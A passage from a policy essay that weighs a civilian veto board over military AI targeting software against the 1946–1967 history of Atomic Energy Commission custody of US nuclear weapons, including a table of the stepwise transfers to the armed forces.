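Board members wouldn't represent the family either, and they may be as angry at the enemy as everyone else. A veto would help only if the law specified what the board must protect, for example by forbidding approval when nobody has measured how often a system mistakes civilians for fighters. The board would then apply a rule the legislature made, which partly answers the complaint that its members are unelected.

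Commanders have their own reasons to want a veto, since a missile that hits a bakery instead of a rocket warehouse is wasted and leaves the warehouse standing. But a brigade commander can't inspect a supplier's training data and may have no choice about using software that headquarters has adopted. A board could demand the data before the brigade had to depend on the software. As with the Pentagon's directive, however, this argument is much weaker for faults that harm only enemy civilians.

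### Custody of the bomb, 1946–1967

For two decades, the Atomic Energy Commission, a civilian agency, held nuclear weapons that the US armed forces wanted to hold themselves. The commission was not a review board and could not forbid a nuclear attack. Its history can still help test the arguments for and against a civilian veto, because the dispute over custody began in peacetime and continued through the Berlin blockade and the Korean War.

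Congress rejected an earlier bill that would have let serving officers sit on the governing board of the Atomic Energy Commission. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 instead put five full-time civilians in charge of developing, making and keeping nuclear weapons. A Military Liaison Committee gave officers a channel to the commission, and an officer headed the commission's Division of Military Application. The Act also let the president order the commission to hand over weapons whenever he thought national defence required it, which in effect allowed him to waive civilian custody with no time limit.

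The Manhattan Project transferred its stockpile to the civilian Atomic Energy Commission in the last weeks of 1946. The stockpile was so small that there was little to dispute at first. In April 1947 President Truman was shocked to learn that the country had only about 13 bombs, none of them assembled.

The head of the liaison committee, Brigadier General Lewis Brereton, asked for custody of the finished weapons that November. Norris Bradbury, the director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, replied that they were too complicated for the armed forces to maintain. Wellerstein finds another motive in the journals of David Lilienthal, the commission's first chairman, who thought that officers were far too eager to use the bomb.

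The government had also not settled who had the authority to order an attack, which was a separate question from custody. According to CrimeReads, Army Secretary Kenneth Royall suggested that the Joint Chiefs of Staff might authorise the use of atomic bombs themselves.

On 21 July 1948, four weeks into the Soviet blockade of Berlin, Defense Secretary James Forrestal asked Truman to transfer custody of atomic weapons to the military. Truman refused. His reasons included the close link between custody and weapons research and "the general world situation". An elected leader thus kept a civilian check in place during a serious crisis, against the advice of his defense secretary and the Joint Chiefs.

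Meanwhile, the commission was coming to depend on the armed forces. From June 1949, military staff did most of the inspection and maintenance at the storage sites, under the commission's supervision. One site had 11 commission employees and about 500 military personnel. Bradbury's argument from expertise no longer held because the soldiers had learned the job, and the commission had no plan for doing the work without them.

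The armed forces then gained custody in steps, most of them small.

| Date | What the armed forces received | What the commission kept |
|---|---|---|
| June 1950 | 90 bomb assemblies without nuclear parts, for training | All the nuclear parts |
| Summer 1950 | Non-nuclear parts for bombs in Britain, on Guam and aboard an aircraft carrier | All the nuclear parts |
| April 1951 | A small number of nuclear parts, later sent to Guam | The rest of the nuclear parts |
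| June 1953 | Nuclear parts to match non-nuclear parts already at some overseas sites and on ships | The rest of the stockpile |
| August 1955 | More weapons, including some thermonuclear ones | Weapons above 600 kilotons, even on military bases |
| February 1959 | All weapons deployed with the armed forces | A reserve at storage sites |
| February 1967 | The last finished weapons | Production and quality checks |

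Truman approved the transfer of the 90 training assemblies about two weeks before the Korean War began. The more important decision came on 6 April 1951. Gordon Dean, who had succeeded Lilienthal, called the White House after learning that the Joint Chiefs had asked for nuclear components. Truman had already decided to agree when he saw Dean that afternoon. According to a history by Y-12, a nuclear weapons plant in Tennessee, Truman described Chinese and Soviet forces massing near Korea and feared they would drive the Americans out. Hewlett and Duncan, in *Atomic Shield*, the commission's official history, call this "a break in civilian custody of weapons".

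Dean left with only the impression that Truman would consult the commission before using a bomb. The commission had no right to refuse the transfer, and one of its members thought that its custody had become "an empty concept".

The armed forces kept asking for custody of more atomic weapons. In the undated *Transfer of Custody of Atomic Weapons*, the Department of Defense said it needed all completed weapons to keep its forces ready and flexible. The acting secretaries of state and defense also recommended transferring all of them in the National Security Council's *Memorandum for the President* (1953). President Eisenhower approved a smaller transfer that June.

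The commission briefly had something close to a veto over the largest bombs on military bases. Under rules agreed in September 1955, nobody could insert the nuclear capsule into one of these bombs unless a commission custodian approved and was present, or an emergency transfer had taken place. The armed forces complained that the rules made units less ready, and a practice alert in June 1955 had already exposed potentially serious delays in the emergency procedure.

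In April 1956 Eisenhower approved an automatic transfer of all finished weapons if certain senior commanders declared a defence emergency. This let the armed forces end civilian custody by their own declaration. According to a summary of the commission's history attached to Belk's *Memorandum from Belk to Bundy, May 15*, written for the White House in 1961, the commission made no concerted effort to defend civilian control after that spring.

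From February 1957, military officers acted as the commission's custodians wherever the armed forces had these large bombs. A base commander could be responsible both for keeping the bombs ready and for guarding them on the civilians' behalf. By 1961 the commission held less than 10% of the stockpile.

Opponents of a veto can point out that civilian custody caused delays and became impractical once crews had to launch missiles within minutes. Feaver's earlier book, *Guarding the Guardians* (1992), describes a conflict between ensuring that nuclear weapons always work when leaders order their use and ensuring that they never go off otherwise. Civilian custody served the second aim but made the first somewhat harder to achieve. Nobody knows whether it would have delayed a real attack, because the United States has not used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945.

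The armed forces also benefited from the argument that they were already under civilian control. The National Security Act of 1947 had created a civilian secretary of defense and barred from the post anyone who had been a regular officer within the previous ten years. According to the Pentagon's custody history, this argument and the military's growing skill "greased the skids" for the transfers.

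Supporters of a veto can reply that the Atomic Energy Commission never had one. A president could take the weapons without its consent, and did so repeatedly. The commission's custody of the weapons also failed to restrain the arms build-up. Its first chairman, David Lilienthal, thought the military's stated requirements were arbitrary, but the stockpile grew from about 13 weapons in 1947 to about 12,300 in 1959.

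Wellerstein attributes the loss of civilian custody to changes in strategy, bureaucracy and technology. Later bombs had their nuclear parts sealed inside, which made separate custody impractical, but he notes that engineers could have designed them differently if custody had been the government's priority. In the 1960s the government turned to coded locks, which let the armed forces keep weapons they couldn't arm without a code. Targeting software could have a similar lock that lets a new version run only with a digital key from the board. The head of government would need a spare key for emergencies, and the system would have to record each use of it.

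The Atomic Energy Commission gave up custody of its last finished nuclear weapons in 1967, when keeping them took 36 staff positions and cost $293,000 a year. It continued to produce weapons, check their quality and modify them. Its authority over how weapons were made and tested therefore lasted longer than its control over weapons that the armed forces might need within minutes. This favours a review board that approves AI systems, although the armed forces never fought as hard to take over the factories as they did to get the bombs.
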